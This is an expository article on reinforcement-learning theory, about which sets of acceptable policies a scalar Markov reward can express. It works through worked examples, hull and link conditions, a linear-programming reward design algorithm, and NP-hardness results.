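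The form of the extra reward matters. Abel and Ho give the example of a marathon runner who stays motivated by trying to run faster than the day before. If the runner rewards each improvement but does not penalize getting slower, the best plan is to repeatedly slow down and improve again. If the extra reward is instead a difference of potentials, with Φ measuring speed, the penalty for getting slower is about as large as the reward for getting faster.

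Abel and Ho connect the freedom to rescale and shift rewards to expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. In that theory, a person's preferences determine their utilities except for a positive scale factor and an added constant. A SOAP constrains the reward function far less, so reward functions that realize the same SOAP can differ on most comparisons between policies.

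### When the environment changes

This disagreement is a familiar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer an expert's reward function from its behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study learners that must use what they infer in a new environment or under new constraints. Even if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly, many reward functions make that policy optimal, and researchers call these the feasible set.

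For an expert who uses π11 in the two-state example, the feasible set contains every reward function with d₁ ≥ 0 and d₂ ≥ 0. The set is unbounded, since multiplying the rewards by a larger positive number keeps them feasible. It also includes the all-zero reward function, under which every policy is optimal. The SOAP {π11} is stricter because π11 must beat the other policies, so d₁ and d₂ must both be strictly positive.

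π11 is optimal in the original environment under all these reward functions, but their optimal policies can differ after a change. Suppose a new rule allows only deterministic policies that use action 1 in at most one state. Under the original rewards, π12 is then optimal, but setting the reward for action 1 in the second state to 2 makes π21 optimal. Both reward functions capture {π11}, so Alice can't determine from that set which one to use after the change.

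Lazzati and Metelli group existing methods by how they deal with this choice. Some pick any reward function from the feasible set and rely on it generalizing well. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, which can be too cautious. Their method minimizes the average loss over a bounded part of the feasible set. Because value is linear in reward, a policy's average value over many reward functions equals its value under the average reward function. The learner can therefore average the rewards once and plan with the result.

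The average depends on the bounds the learner uses. Lazzati and Metelli show that keeping every reward between −1 and 1 and weighting all such reward functions equally can make some policies optimal for a larger share of the reward functions than others. They instead choose bounds that give each deterministic policy an equal share.

In the two-state example, the simple bounds already give each policy equal weight, because each is optimal for a quarter of the reward functions. Averaging the reward functions that favour π11 gives a reward of 1/3 for action 1 and −1/3 for action 2 in both states. Under the new rule, this average slightly favours π12, only because the agent visits the first state earlier. If Alice originally wanted action 1 for its effect in the second state, π12 is the wrong policy.

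A reward function that Alice builds from a SOAP will still rank policies in a new environment, but the ranking partly depends on which of the many suitable reward functions she happened to choose.

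## Which sets no scalar reward can express

Some SOAPs have infinitely many suitable reward functions, and others have none. Abel and colleagues prove (Theorem 4.1) that each of their three kinds of task (SOAPs, policy orderings and trajectory orderings) includes at least one task that, in some environment, no Markov reward function can realize.

One example of each kind is enough to prove this. Abel and colleagues give two for SOAPs. In the first, Alice tries to separate two policies that always behave the same way. In the second, the either-or task, all the policies behave differently, but their values can't vary independently.

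### A state the agent never visits

In one environment with two states, the agent starts in the first state and stays there whatever it does. Alice's SOAP is {π21}. The policies π21 and π22 both always take action 2 in the first state and differ only in the second, which the agent never reaches. With a discount factor of 0.9, both have the visitation vector (0, 10, 0, 0), so every reward function gives them the same value. Alice needs π21 to be strictly better than π22, so no reward function realizes her SOAP under either criterion.

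Alice can easily repair this failure by also accepting π22. A reward of 1 for action 2 in the first state then captures her set. She loses something only if she cares what Bob would do if someone moved him to the second state, which doesn't affect a value computed from the start state.

Miura sets such cases aside by calling a SOAP consistent when no good policy has the same visitation vector as a bad one. Abel and colleagues note that Silviu Pitis's axioms for reward also exclude such preferences.

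### The either-or task

The either-or task {π12, π21} is consistent, since all four policies in the two-state example have different visitation vectors. Write R(1, 2) for the reward for action 2 in the first state, and likewise for the other pairs. The four values are

V(π11) = 5.263 R(1, 1) + 4.737 R(2, 1)

V(π22) = 5.263 R(1, 2) + 4.737 R(2, 2)

V(π12) = 5.263 R(1, 1) + 4.737 R(2, 2)

V(π21) = 5.263 R(1, 2) + 4.737 R(2, 1)

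The first two lines contain the same four terms as the last two, so

V(π11) + V(π22) = V(π12) + V(π21)

for every reward function. If π12 and π21 both had higher values than π11 and π22, the right side would be larger than the left, which is impossible. No reward function realizes the task under the range criterion, and therefore none does under the equal criterion.

Abel and colleagues prove this differently. If action 1 is optimal in the first state, it is optimal there no matter what the agent does in the second. A reward function that makes π12 and π21 optimal therefore makes both actions optimal in both states, so π11 and π22 are optimal too. This proves that no reward function works under the equal criterion. The sum proves the same for the range criterion as well, because it shows that under every reward function, at least one bad policy does at least as well as one of the good ones.

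The same example completes the proof of the theorem. No reward function realizes the either-or task when it is written as a policy ordering with two levels. For trajectory orderings, Abel and colleagues use runs of two steps and rank the two runs that use both actions above the two that repeat one. The good runs have returns of R(1, 1) + 0.9 R(2, 2) and R(1, 2) + 0.9 R(2, 1). The bad ones have returns of R(1, 1) + 0.9 R(2, 1) and R(1, 2) + 0.9 R(2, 2). The two good returns again have the same sum as the two bad ones, so no reward function can make both good returns higher than both bad ones.

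### Always move in the same direction

The opposite set, {π11, π22}, contains the policies that take the same action in every state. The same equation, with the good and bad policies exchanged, shows that no scalar reward can express this set. It is a small version of the grid task "always move in the same direction".

On a real grid, the reason Alice's SOAP fails depends on how the robot moves. Suppose the robot starts in the bottom left corner of a 3 × 3 grid, its moves always succeed, and bumping into a wall leaves it where it is. "Always right" then visits only the bottom row, so 4,095 other policies behave identically. Alice's list of four policies excludes all of them, so her SOAP fails, as {π21} did above, because the excluded policies differ from "always right" only in cells the robot never visits.

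If she accepts every policy that behaves like one of the four, a reward function does capture her task. She can give 0 for any action in the start cell, for moving right in the other two cells of the bottom row, and for moving up in the other two cells of the left column, and −1 for everything else. "Always left" and "always down" never leave the start cell. "Always right" and "always up" share no cell after the first step, so once the robot has left the start cell, its position shows which direction it chose.

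On a slippery grid, where the robot sometimes slides sideways, its position no longer shows this. "Always right" and "always up" can both reach every cell. If both are optimal, moving right and moving up are both best actions in every cell, because a policy that took a worse action in a cell it visits could be improved. Any mixture of right and up moves is then also optimal, including one that changes direction at every cell. Alice rejects those mixtures. Adding policies that behave identically to "always right" or "always up" doesn't help, because the mixtures behave differently from both.

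A cleaner version, from Abel and his co-authors' plain-language account for DeepMind (2021), is the task of circling a block clockwise or counterclockwise. Both policies pass through every cell of the loop even if the robot never slips. If both are optimal, so is a policy that moves clockwise in the start cell and counterclockwise in the next, which keeps the robot moving between those two cells forever. Whether a clockwise move is right depends on which way the robot was already going, which can't be determined from its current cell alone.

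Abel and colleagues describe inexpressible tasks more generally as those involving policies whose values must be correlated. They say that a reward function is unlikely to place two nearly identical policies at opposite ends of an ordering. That intuition suits orderings better than SOAPs. Many reward functions realize the SOAP {π11}, even though it accepts π11 and rejects π12, which differs from π11 in only one state. In the either-or task, Alice's difficulty comes from all four policies together, because any reward that raises the values of both good policies must also raise the value of at least one bad policy.

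### The equal criterion: a list of allowed actions for each state

Suppose Alice lists at least one allowed action for each state and accepts every policy that always chooses from these lists. The set of policies she accepts is called a product set. If every policy visits every state, some reward function realizes a SOAP under the equal criterion exactly when the SOAP is a product set.

A scalar reward can express any set of policies defined by a list of allowed actions for each state. The reward is 0 for each allowed action and −1 for any other action. A policy that takes only allowed actions has a value of 0. Any other policy takes a forbidden action in some state it visits, so its value is below 0. For example, {π11, π12} allows only action 1 in the first state and either action in the second. Under this reward, the policies in the set have a value of 0 and the others have a value of −5.263.

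For the other direction, start with any reward function and let V*(s) be the highest value the agent can obtain from state s. Define the loss of action a in state s as

L(s, a) = V*(s) − [R(s, a) + γ E V*(s′)]

where E averages over the possible next states s′. The loss is how much the agent gives up by taking a once and acting optimally afterwards. It is 0 for the best actions and positive for the others. Rearranging gives

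R(s, a) = V*(s) − γ E V*(s′) − L(s, a).

The first two terms are potential-based shaping with Φ = −V*, so over a whole run they add V*(s₀) to the value of every policy, where s₀ is the start state. What remains is

V(π) = V*(s₀) − Σₛ L(s, π(s)) ρ(s, π(s)).

If π visits every state, then every ρ(s, π(s)) is positive, so π is optimal exactly when it takes a zero-loss action in every state. The optimal policies are therefore all the combinations of zero-loss actions, which form a product set.

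Apart from shaping, then, every reward function assigns a penalty to each action in each state. The reward of 0 or −1 is the simplest one for a given product set. Alice can change the size of a penalty, but she can't make the penalty in one state depend on what the agent does in another.

With this condition, she can test many SOAPs by inspection. If she accepts two policies that differ in three states, she must also accept the six other combinations of their actions in those states. In the two-state example, a product set has one, two or four members, so a set of three policies cannot meet the condition. This also shows why "anything except π22", which has three members, fails the equal criterion.

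### Stochastic policies, and rock, paper and scissors

Skalse and Abate give a version of this result that includes stochastic policies. They show in Proposition 1 that a set of policies is the optimal set of some reward function if and only if there is a non-empty list of allowed actions for each state such that the set contains exactly the policies that give positive probability only to allowed actions. Their reward function also gives 0 for allowed actions and −1 for the rest.

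A reward function therefore can't single out a random policy. For example, the task might be to "play rock, paper and scissors equally often" in an environment with one state. If the policy that plays each with probability 1/3 is optimal, all three actions are on the allowed list, so "always play rock" is optimal too. Relaxing the equal criterion doesn't help, because the random policy's value is the average of the values of "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" and can't be higher than all three.

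Skalse and Abate define an optimal policy as one with the highest expected value from the initial states. Such a policy can act badly in states it never visits. In proving Proposition 1, however, they assume that an optimal policy takes a best action in every state, and they state the proposition without assuming that the agent visits every state.

For instance, suppose a robot leaves a building by the left or right door, never returns, and then repeatedly takes action 1 or action 2. The reward is −1 for action 2 behind either door and 0 for everything else. A deterministic policy is optimal if it takes action 1 behind the door it uses, whatever it would do behind the other. Policy A uses the right door but would take action 2 behind the left. Policy B uses the left door and takes action 1 there. Both are optimal, but a policy that uses the left door like B and takes action 2 behind it like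 A is not. The optimal policies therefore don't form a product set, although a reward function realizes them.

The other direction of Proposition 1 also fails in this building. Allowing only the left door, and only action 1 behind each door, defines a product set containing one policy. Changing that policy to take action 2 behind the right door doesn't change its value, because it never goes through that door, so no reward function makes the original policy uniquely optimal. The proposition is correct as stated if every policy visits every state, or if "optimal" means optimal from every state.

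### The geometric picture

The product-set condition has a geometric meaning. The visitation vectors of all policies, including stochastic ones, form a polytope, a flat-sided shape that can have any number of dimensions. Karwowski and colleagues state that it lies in a space of |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. That is fewer than the number of state-action pairs because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The two-state example has four pairs but two dimensions, so its polytope is a rectangle.

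A reward function defines a direction in this space, and the optimal vectors lie furthest in that direction. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) proves the standard fact that these vectors always form a face of the polytope. A face is the part that touches a flat surface when the polytope rests against it, such as a corner or an edge. The whole polytope also counts as a face, because a reward function can make all policies equally good.

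The nine faces of a rectangle (four corners, four sides and the whole rectangle) correspond to the nine product sets in the two-state example. The either-or task consists of two opposite corners, and the straight line through them cuts through the rectangle.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that, under an added assumption, the faces of the visitation polytope are arranged in the same way as those of the set of stochastic policies. Each face of the set of stochastic policies consists of all policies that use only a given list of allowed actions in each state, so the faces of the visitation polytope again correspond to the product sets.

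The geometry of faces also limits what an observer can learn from an expert who mixes acceptable policies. Suppose the expert tosses one coin at the start and then follows π12 or π21 forever. The expert's average visitation vector is the centre of the rectangle, and the only face that contains the centre is the whole rectangle. Every reward function that makes this behaviour optimal therefore makes all four policies optimal. An observer inferring a reward from this average can conclude only that the expert is indifferent between the four policies, even though the expert never follows π11 or π22.

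### The range criterion: hulls that don't meet

Under the range criterion, the good policies need not tie, so they need not form a face. The good hull is the set of all weighted averages of the good policies' visitation vectors, and the bad hull is defined the same way for the bad policies. Miura's Proposition 2 shows that a scalar reward function with a threshold separates good policies from bad ones if and only if the two hulls have no point in common.

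The "only if" part holds because value is linear. Suppose every good policy has a value of at least c and every bad policy has a value below c. Then every weighted average of good vectors also has a value of at least c, and every weighted average of bad vectors has a value below c, so the two hulls share no point.

For the "if" part, Miura relies on a 1965 result by Olvi Mangasarian on separating patterns by linear programming. If the hulls of two finite sets of points don't meet, a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) fits strictly between them. The rewards are the coefficients in the equation of this boundary, and the threshold c fixes its position.

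In the rectangle, the good hull of the either-or task is one diagonal and the bad hull is the other. They cross at (2.632, 2.632, 2.368, 2.368), the visitation vector of an agent that chooses its action by a fair coin toss in each state, so no line can separate them. For "anything except π22", the good hull is a triangle and the bad hull is the remaining corner, so a line can separate them.

The condition needs no separate rule for unvisited states. If a good policy and a bad one differ only in states that neither visits, they have the same visitation vector, and that vector lies in both hulls.

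Abel and colleagues hoped that later work would characterize all inexpressible tasks, perhaps from axioms of rationality. Miura's condition does this for SOAPs under the range criterion, using geometry instead of axioms. Miura adds that SOAPs can violate the independence axiom of expected utility theory. If the hulls meet, Alice can use a shared point to check why no reward function works. The point describes a lottery over good policies and a lottery over bad ones with the same expected discounted visits to every state-action pair, so the two lotteries have the same expected return under every reward function. A linear program can search for a reward function and detect when none exists.

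### Good policies must be linked

Drawing the hulls is impractical for more than a few states, but a simpler necessary condition quickly rules out many SOAPs. If a reward function realizes a SOAP under the range criterion, then Alice can turn any good policy into any other by changing the action in one state at a time, with every intermediate policy also in the set.

The proof applies policy improvement to a good policy, one state at a time, until the policy is optimal in every state. None of these changes lowers the start-state value, and every bad policy has a lower start-state value than every good one, so every policy this produces is good.

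Two good policies may lead to different optimal policies. But the policies that are optimal in every state are exactly the combinations of zero-loss actions, so Alice can turn one optimal policy into the other by changing the action in one state at a time. Every policy in between is optimal and therefore good, so the two original policies are connected. Abel and colleagues argue in terms of a single optimal policy π*, which leaves out this last step, needed when several policies are optimal.

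The proof works even if the agent never visits some states, because it needs only that no change lowers the start-state value.

"Always move in the same direction", expressed as a set of four policies, fails this test on any grid with at least two cells. Each policy differs from the others in every cell, so no two are one change apart and the set has no links. This holds for both criteria and every kind of movement. The clockwise and counterclockwise policies fail in the same way.

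For SOAPs with two policies, the condition makes the range and equal criteria agree when every policy visits every state. If a reward function realizes such a SOAP under the range criterion, the two policies must differ in exactly one state. They therefore form a product set, which a reward function can also realize under the equal criterion.

The bad policies, if there are any, must be linked too, because reversing the sign of every reward reverses the order of the policies and puts all the bad ones above the good ones. A SOAP is therefore expressible under the range criterion exactly when its complement is, as long as neither is empty. The equal criterion lacks this symmetry. For example, a reward function can make π22 the only optimal policy, but none can make exactly the other three optimal.

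Even when both groups are linked, a reward function may not exist. Suppose a robot repeatedly patrols three rooms in the same order, and in each room shines its lamp brightly (action 1) or dimly (action 2). Alice accepts a policy if the lamp never goes from dim back to bright within a lap. The good policies are π111, π112, π122 and π222, each one change from the next. The four bad policies also form a chain: π121, π221, π211, π212.

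But π111 and π222 between them use each action once in every room, and so do π121 and π212. Therefore

V(π111) + V(π222) = V(π121) + V(π212)

for every reward function, and the two good policies on the left can't both beat the two bad ones on the right. The good and bad hulls meet halfway between π111 and π222. So a failed link test is conclusive, but a SOAP that passes it still needs the hull test.

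### Changing the transitions or the discount

When no reward function expresses a task, as with the either-or task, Alice can't always fix this by also changing the transition probabilities or the discount factor. Abel and colleagues show in Proposition 4.2 that, for some choices of states, actions, start state and discount factor, there is a task that no combination of transition probabilities and rewards realizes. The same is true if the transitions are fixed and Alice can choose the discount factor along with the rewards.

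They assert in their proof, but do not derive, that the either-or task is inexpressible for all transitions and discount factors. The earlier equation is enough to show this for the discount factor. If the two states alternate, changing γ changes the weights 5.263 and 4.737, but the same terms still appear on both sides.

The equation can fail if the transitions are changed so that the agent's actions affect how often it visits each state. For example, let action 1 keep the agent where it is and action 2 move it to the other state. With γ = 0.9, the reward is 1 for action 1 in the second state and 0 for everything else. The policy π21 moves to the second state and stays there, so its value is 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9. The other three policies have a value of 0. The good policies therefore total 9 and the bad ones 0, so the equation no longer holds and can't be used to rule out a reward that expresses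 the task.

The task still fails, because π12 only ties with π11 and π22. No other rewards can help with these transitions, since π12 and π11 both stay in the first state forever and have the same visitation vector.

The link test shows why no other choice of transitions works either. The policies π12 and π21 differ in both states, so Alice has to change the action in one state first. Changing π12's action in the first state gives π22, and changing it in the second gives π11. Both are bad, so the set has no link. The policies and the changes between them depend only on the states and actions, so Alice could not make the task expressible even by choosing the transitions and discount factor together with the rewards.

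### All 15 sets in the two-state example

The conditions settle every SOAP in the original two-state example, where the states alternate.

| SOAPs | Number | Equal criterion | Range criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| Two policies that differ in one state: {π11, π12}, {π21, π22}, {π11, π21}, {π12, π22} | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| All four policies | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Three policies | 4 | No | Yes |
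| Two policies that differ in both states: {π12, π21}, {π11, π22} | 2 | No | No |

Nine of the 15 sets are therefore expressible under the equal criterion and 13 under the range criterion. Neither criterion admits the two diagonals.

Rewards of 0 and −1 are enough to express each of the nine product sets. For a set of three policies, Alice can reward the actions opposite to those of the one bad policy. To accept everything except π21, she gives a reward of 1 for action 1 in the first state and for action 2 in the second, and 0 otherwise. Then π21 has a value of 0 and the other three have values of at least 4.737, so any threshold above 0 and up to 4.737 separates them.

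In larger environments, reward can express a smaller share of SOAPs than 13 out of 15. With four states and three actions, there are about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible SOAPs. If every policy visits every state, Alice can choose any of seven non-empty lists of allowed actions in each state, so a reward can satisfy the equal criterion for only 7⁴ = 2,401 of the SOAPs.

For the range criterion, a theorem published by Thomas Cover in 1965 limits how many ways a flat boundary can divide a set of points. Four points in a plane allow at most 14 divisions, and excluding the one with no good policies leaves the 13 found above. The 81 policies with four states and three actions lie in eight dimensions, where the limit is about 6.5 × 10¹⁰. That is far more than 2,401, but still less than one in 10¹³ of the possible SOAPs.

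These shares count every SOAP equally. Most of these sets contain about half of all policies, with no pattern Alice could describe, so the tasks she would want to specify may be expressible much more often.

### Does every environment have an inexpressible set?

Abel and Ho informally restate Theorem 4.1 as the claim that any finite environment has a SOAP that no Markov reward function expresses. The original theorem is only that some environments have such a SOAP.

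The restatement is false for an environment with one state. A policy there is a choice of one action, and Alice can set the reward for each action separately. For any acceptable set, she can give a reward of 1 for the accepted actions and 0 for the others. For example, if the actions are rock, paper and scissors and the acceptable set is {rock, paper}, she gives 1 for rock and paper and 0 for scissors. With γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies all have a value of 10 and the others a value of 0, so every SOAP is expressible under both criteria.

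Some set of policies cannot be expressed by any scalar reward whenever at least two states each offer at least two actions. Alice can take any policy, change its action in two such states, and accept only the original and the changed version. Because these policies differ in two states, the set has no link, and no reward function realizes it under either criterion. This argument holds for all transitions and all discount factors below 1. It confirms a 2021 remark by Abel and colleagues that such examples "likely exist" whenever there is more than one state and more than one action.

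With only one state, a scalar reward can express any set of acceptable policies. If there are |A| actions, the policies are |A| points in |A| − 1 dimensions. Three actions give the corners of a triangle, and four give the corners of a tetrahedron. A flat boundary can separate any group of these corners from the rest.

With at least two states and two actions, scalar reward cannot express every set of acceptable policies. The environment's |A|^|S| policies correspond to points in at most |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, and there are at least 2 more policies than dimensions. By Radon's theorem, the points can therefore be divided into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. If Alice accepts the policies in one group and rejects those in the other, no scalar reward function can express her choice.

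## Deciding whether a reward exists, and constructing it

Alice can test a small SOAP by hand, but for larger ones she needs a procedure that either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. Abel and colleagues call this the reward design problem, which takes an environment and a task and asks for a reward function that realizes the task in that environment. They prove that an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time for SOAPs, policy orderings and trajectory orderings (Theorem 4.3). The same algorithm decides whether any reward function can express the task (Corollary 4.4).

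In other work, such as Devidze's, "reward design" often means modifying an existing reward function, but Alice starts with only a list of policies.

### The algorithm

The algorithm relies on linear programming, a standard method for making a linear quantity as large as possible subject to linear equations and inequalities. Start-state value is linear in the rewards, so Alice can treat the rewards as unknowns and write her SOAP as constraints on them. For the equal criterion, the steps are:

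1. List the fringe, which consists of the bad policies that differ from some good policy in exactly one state.
2. Compute the visitation vector ρ of every good policy and every fringe policy.
3. Pick one good policy g₀. For every other good policy g, write the equation R · ρ(g) = R · ρ(g₀).
4. For every fringe policy f, write the inequality R · ρ(f) + ε ≤ R · ρ(g₀). The margin ε is one more unknown, shared by all these inequalities.
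5. Find the rewards R that satisfy all the constraints with the largest possible ε.
6. If ε is positive, return R. Otherwise, report that no reward function exists.

Step 2 requires solving one system of linear equations per policy. The discounted visits to a state equal γ times the discounted visits that flow into it from every state, including itself, plus 1 if it is the start state. In the two-state example, the visits v₁ and v₂ satisfy v₁ = 1 + 0.9 v₂ and v₂ = 0.9 v₁, which gives 5.263 and 4.737, as before.

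The margin ε is needed because linear programs can't handle strict inequalities. If Alice only required each good policy to do at least as well as the fringe, a reward of 0 everywhere would satisfy every constraint but give Bob no information about which policies are good. With the margin, the all-zero reward satisfies the constraints only when ε = 0, so the program never returns it as an answer.

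The published algorithm needs a limit on the size of the rewards but doesn't set one. Multiplying the rewards by 1,000 also multiplies the margin by 1,000, so an expressible task has no largest margin, and the solver reports an unbounded problem instead of returning an answer. Requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1 fixes this. The limit doesn't change which tasks Alice can express, because she can scale down any reward function to fit it without changing the order of the policies.

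If Alice accepts every policy, the fringe is empty and nothing limits ε, however small the rewards are. In that case, she can skip the program and use a reward of 0 everywhere.

### Running it on the two-state example

Take {π11, π12}, the policies that use action 1 in the first state. Changing one action in either of them gives the other good policy, π21 or π22, so the fringe is {π21, π22}. As before, let d₁ and d₂ be the reward for action 1 minus the reward for action 2 in the first and second states. With π11 as g₀, the constraints are

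V(π11) = V(π12), or 4.737 d₂ = 0

V(π21) + ε ≤ V(π11), or ε ≤ 5.263 d₁

V(π22) + ε ≤ V(π11), or ε ≤ 5.263 d₁ + 4.737 d₂.

The equation makes d₂ zero, so both inequalities become ε ≤ 5.263 d₁. With rewards between −1 and 1, d₁ is at most 2, so the largest margin is about 10.53. One solution gives 1 for action 1 in the first state, −1 for action 2 there, and 0 for both actions in the second state. The good policies then have a value of 5.263 and the bad ones −5.263. Any other common reward for the two actions in the second state would give the same margin, so the solver's choice among these solutions is arbitrary.

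For the either-or task {π12, π21}, the fringe is {π11, π22}. With π12 as g₀, the constraints are

V(π12) = V(π21), or 5.263 d₁ = 4.737 d₂

V(π11) + ε ≤ V(π12), or ε ≤ −4.737 d₂

V(π22) + ε ≤ V(π12), or ε ≤ 5.263 d₁.

The equation turns the last line into ε ≤ 4.737 d₂. Adding this to the line above it gives 2ε ≤ 0, so the largest margin is 0 and the algorithm reports failure. This is the correct result because the task's good and bad policies always have the same total value.

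For the range criterion, Alice drops the equations and requires every good policy's value to exceed every fringe policy's value by at least ε. She can use fewer constraints by adding a threshold c as another unknown, as in Miura's version of the problem. Every good policy must then have a value of at least c and every fringe policy a value of at most c − ε, which takes one constraint per policy instead of one per pair.

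| SOAP | Fringe | Margin, equal criterion | Margin, range criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| {π11} | π12, π21 | 9.474 | 9.474 |
| {π11, π12} | π21, π22 | 10.526 | 10.526 |
| {π11, π12, π21} | π22 | 0 | 9.474 |
| {π12, π21} | π11, π22 | 0 | 0 |

Small margins let an agent with a fixed tolerance choose a bad policy, and they also cause numerical problems. Suppose Alice accepts a single policy, and a bad policy differs from it only in a state that takes 200 steps to reach. With γ = 0.9, a reward 200 steps away is multiplied by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, so if rewards lie between −1 and 1, the margin can't exceed about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. Many solvers ignore differences smaller than about 10⁻⁶, so the program may wrongly report failure or return rewards that don't realize the task. Exact fractions avoid this, but make the arithmetic slower.

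### Why checking the fringe is enough

For {π11}, the program never checks π22. In larger environments it leaves nearly all the bad policies unchecked, so Alice needs a guarantee that none of these does as well as a good one.

One half of the guarantee is easy to prove. Every fringe policy is bad, so any reward function that realizes the SOAP also satisfies the program's constraints with a positive margin. If the largest margin is 0, no reward function realizes the SOAP.

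For the other half, suppose the program returns rewards with a positive margin. Any good policy can then be improved one state at a time until it is optimal in every state. None of these changes lowers the start-state value, so none can turn a good policy into a bad one, because the first bad policy reached would be on the fringe, and every fringe policy has a lower start-state value than every good one. The final policy, π*, is therefore good as well as optimal in every state.

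Improving any bad policy b in the same way leads to an optimal policy. If that policy is not π*, single-state changes lead from it to π* through optimal policies, as in the proof of the link test. The start-state value never decreases along the whole path from b to π*.

Since b is bad and π* is good, the path must enter the good set somewhere. The policy just before the first entry is bad and one change away from a good policy, so it is on the fringe, and its value is at least ε below that of every good policy. The value of b is no higher, so b also falls short of every good policy by at least ε. The margin on the fringe therefore extends to all bad policies. The argument works for both criteria because it does not require the good policies to have equal value.

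### Counting the fringe

Abel, Dabney and colleagues state in *Appendix*, the supplement to their paper, that the fringe contains at most |A| policies for each good one. This bound is too low. Each policy has |S|(|A| − 1) neighbours, because its action can be changed in any of |S| states to any of |A| − 1 others. With four states and three actions, a SOAP with one member has eight policies on its fringe, but the stated bound allows only three. The error doesn't show in the two-state example because both formulas give 2 for a single good policy.

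The correct bound is |S|(|A| − 1) times the number of good policies. Theorem 4.3 still holds, because the missing factor is at most the number of states, and the description of the environment already lists the states.

The correct count appears in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), which studies an attacker who tampers with an environment so that an agent adopts a policy of the attacker's choosing. The attacker's requirement, written out directly, is one inequality for each of the |A|^|S| − 1 other policies. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, if every policy visits every state, the target beats all other policies by a given margin exactly when it beats its |S||A| − |S| neighbours, the policies that differ from it in one state, by that margin. With ten states and four actions, this replaces 1,048,575 inequalities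 with 30.

Alice's program for a SOAP with one member is the same calculation the attacker makes when changing only the rewards. The attacker can also change the transition probabilities. The visitation vectors then become unknowns too, and the constraints are no longer linear because they multiply these vectors by unknown rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues note that the combined problem is hard to solve in general, while the problem of changing only the rewards is manageable. Alice would face the same difficulty if she tried to redesign the environment along with the reward.

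### What "polynomial time" means here

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. For the reward design problem, the input includes the full list of good policies, and each policy on the list adds to the computation Alice must do.

This works well when the list of acceptable policies is short. On a grid of 100 cells, the task "always move in the same direction" has only four acceptable policies. Each has 300 neighbours, so the program handles 1,204 policies and 400 unknown rewards, which an ordinary computer can manage.

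A list of acceptable policies is a poor way to specify a task when the list is too long to write down, as it would be if half of the roughly 10¹⁸ policies for thirty states and four actions were acceptable.

Policy orderings have the same limitation. Alice states every comparison she cares about, so the program needs no fringe and has one constraint per comparison. Abel and colleagues say that solving it takes computation roughly proportional to the cube of the number of constraints, which can reach |A|^|S|.

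Trajectory orderings are even simpler, because the return of a run is the sum of its rewards weighted by 1, γ, γ² and so on. Alice can therefore write the constraints without computing visitation vectors or knowing the transition probabilities.

If Alice gives the algorithm a short condition that defines the good policies instead of a long list of them, the problem becomes hard in general. The reason involves satisfiability, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a logical formula with yes-or-no variables has an assignment that makes it true.

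Suppose a robot repeatedly visits a series of rooms in a fixed order and chooses action 1 or 2 in each. There is one room for each variable of the formula, where action 1 sets the variable to true and action 2 sets it to false, followed by two more rooms. Alice accepts the policy that always takes action 2. She also accepts any policy that takes action 1 in both of the last two rooms and whose actions in the variable rooms make the formula true.

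If no assignment makes the formula true, Alice's SOAP contains only "always action 2", and some reward function realizes it. If an assignment does, the SOAP also contains policies that differ from "always action 2" in both of the last rooms. Changing one room's action at a time can't turn "always action 2" into any of these policies without leaving the SOAP, so no reward function works. Deciding whether Alice's task is expressible therefore also decides whether the formula can be true. Since her condition is only slightly longer than the formula, the decision is NP-hard when she describes the SOAP by a condition instead of listing its policies.

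Some short descriptions cause no difficulty. When Alice lists the allowed actions in each state, she can write down rewards of 0 and −1 without running any program. Banihashem and colleagues have trouble with such lists because they also require the new rewards to stay as close as possible to existing ones.

The fallback is a local search. It starts from the admissible policy that performs best under the original rewards and estimates how much the rewards must change for an agent to adopt it. Each policy's score is the size of that change minus the agent's performance under the original rewards. The search then tries forbidding one of the policy's actions, and moves to the best remaining policy if that lowers the score.

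In three small navigation tasks, the search scored 1.59, 3.82 and 7.92 (lower is better), while simply promoting the starting policy scored 1.59, 14.96 and 9.46. The search can never do worse than its starting point, but it may stop before finding the lowest-scoring solution.

### Choosing rewards from a fixed menu

Theorem 4.3 requires the reward function to come from a family "with infinitely many outputs". Any particular reward function in a finite environment uses only finitely many numbers, but the solver must be able to choose those numbers freely, for instance 0.37 if the constraints require it.

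Designers often want to use only a few reward values instead, such as 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the reward design problem with finitely many reward values is NP-hard (Theorem 4.5). Their proof is for policy orderings, with a reward of 0 or 1 that depends on the state the agent arrives in.

The proof reduces a form of 3-SAT to a reward design problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of clauses, each with three variables, can all be true at once. In this form, some clauses require at least one of their variables to be true, and the others require at least one to be false. This form is NP-hard.

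The environment has one state in which the agent chooses an action, and the run then ends in one of several final states. A policy is therefore a choice of one action, and its value is the expected reward of the final state it leads to.

Two of the actions lead with certainty to final states that serve as reference points. Alice ranks one below the other. Since rewards can only be 0 or 1, the lower-ranked state must have reward 0 and the higher-ranked state reward 1. Each variable has its own final state, where a reward of 1 means "true" and 0 means "false".

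Each clause gets an action that leads to the final states of its three variables with probability 1/3 each, so the action's value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If the clause needs at least one true variable, Alice ranks its action above the lower reference action, which rules out 0. If the clause needs at least one false variable, she ranks its action below the higher reference action, which rules out 1. A reward function therefore realizes her ordering exactly when it encodes an assignment that satisfies every clause. Abel and colleagues also add a final state for the negation of each variable, but the argument doesn't need these states.

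With unrestricted rewards, the same ordering is easy to satisfy. Alice can keep the reference rewards at 0 and 1 and give every variable's state a reward of 1/2, which is a valid reward even though it represents neither true nor false. Every clause action then has a value of 1/2, which satisfies all her comparisons even if the puzzle has no solution.

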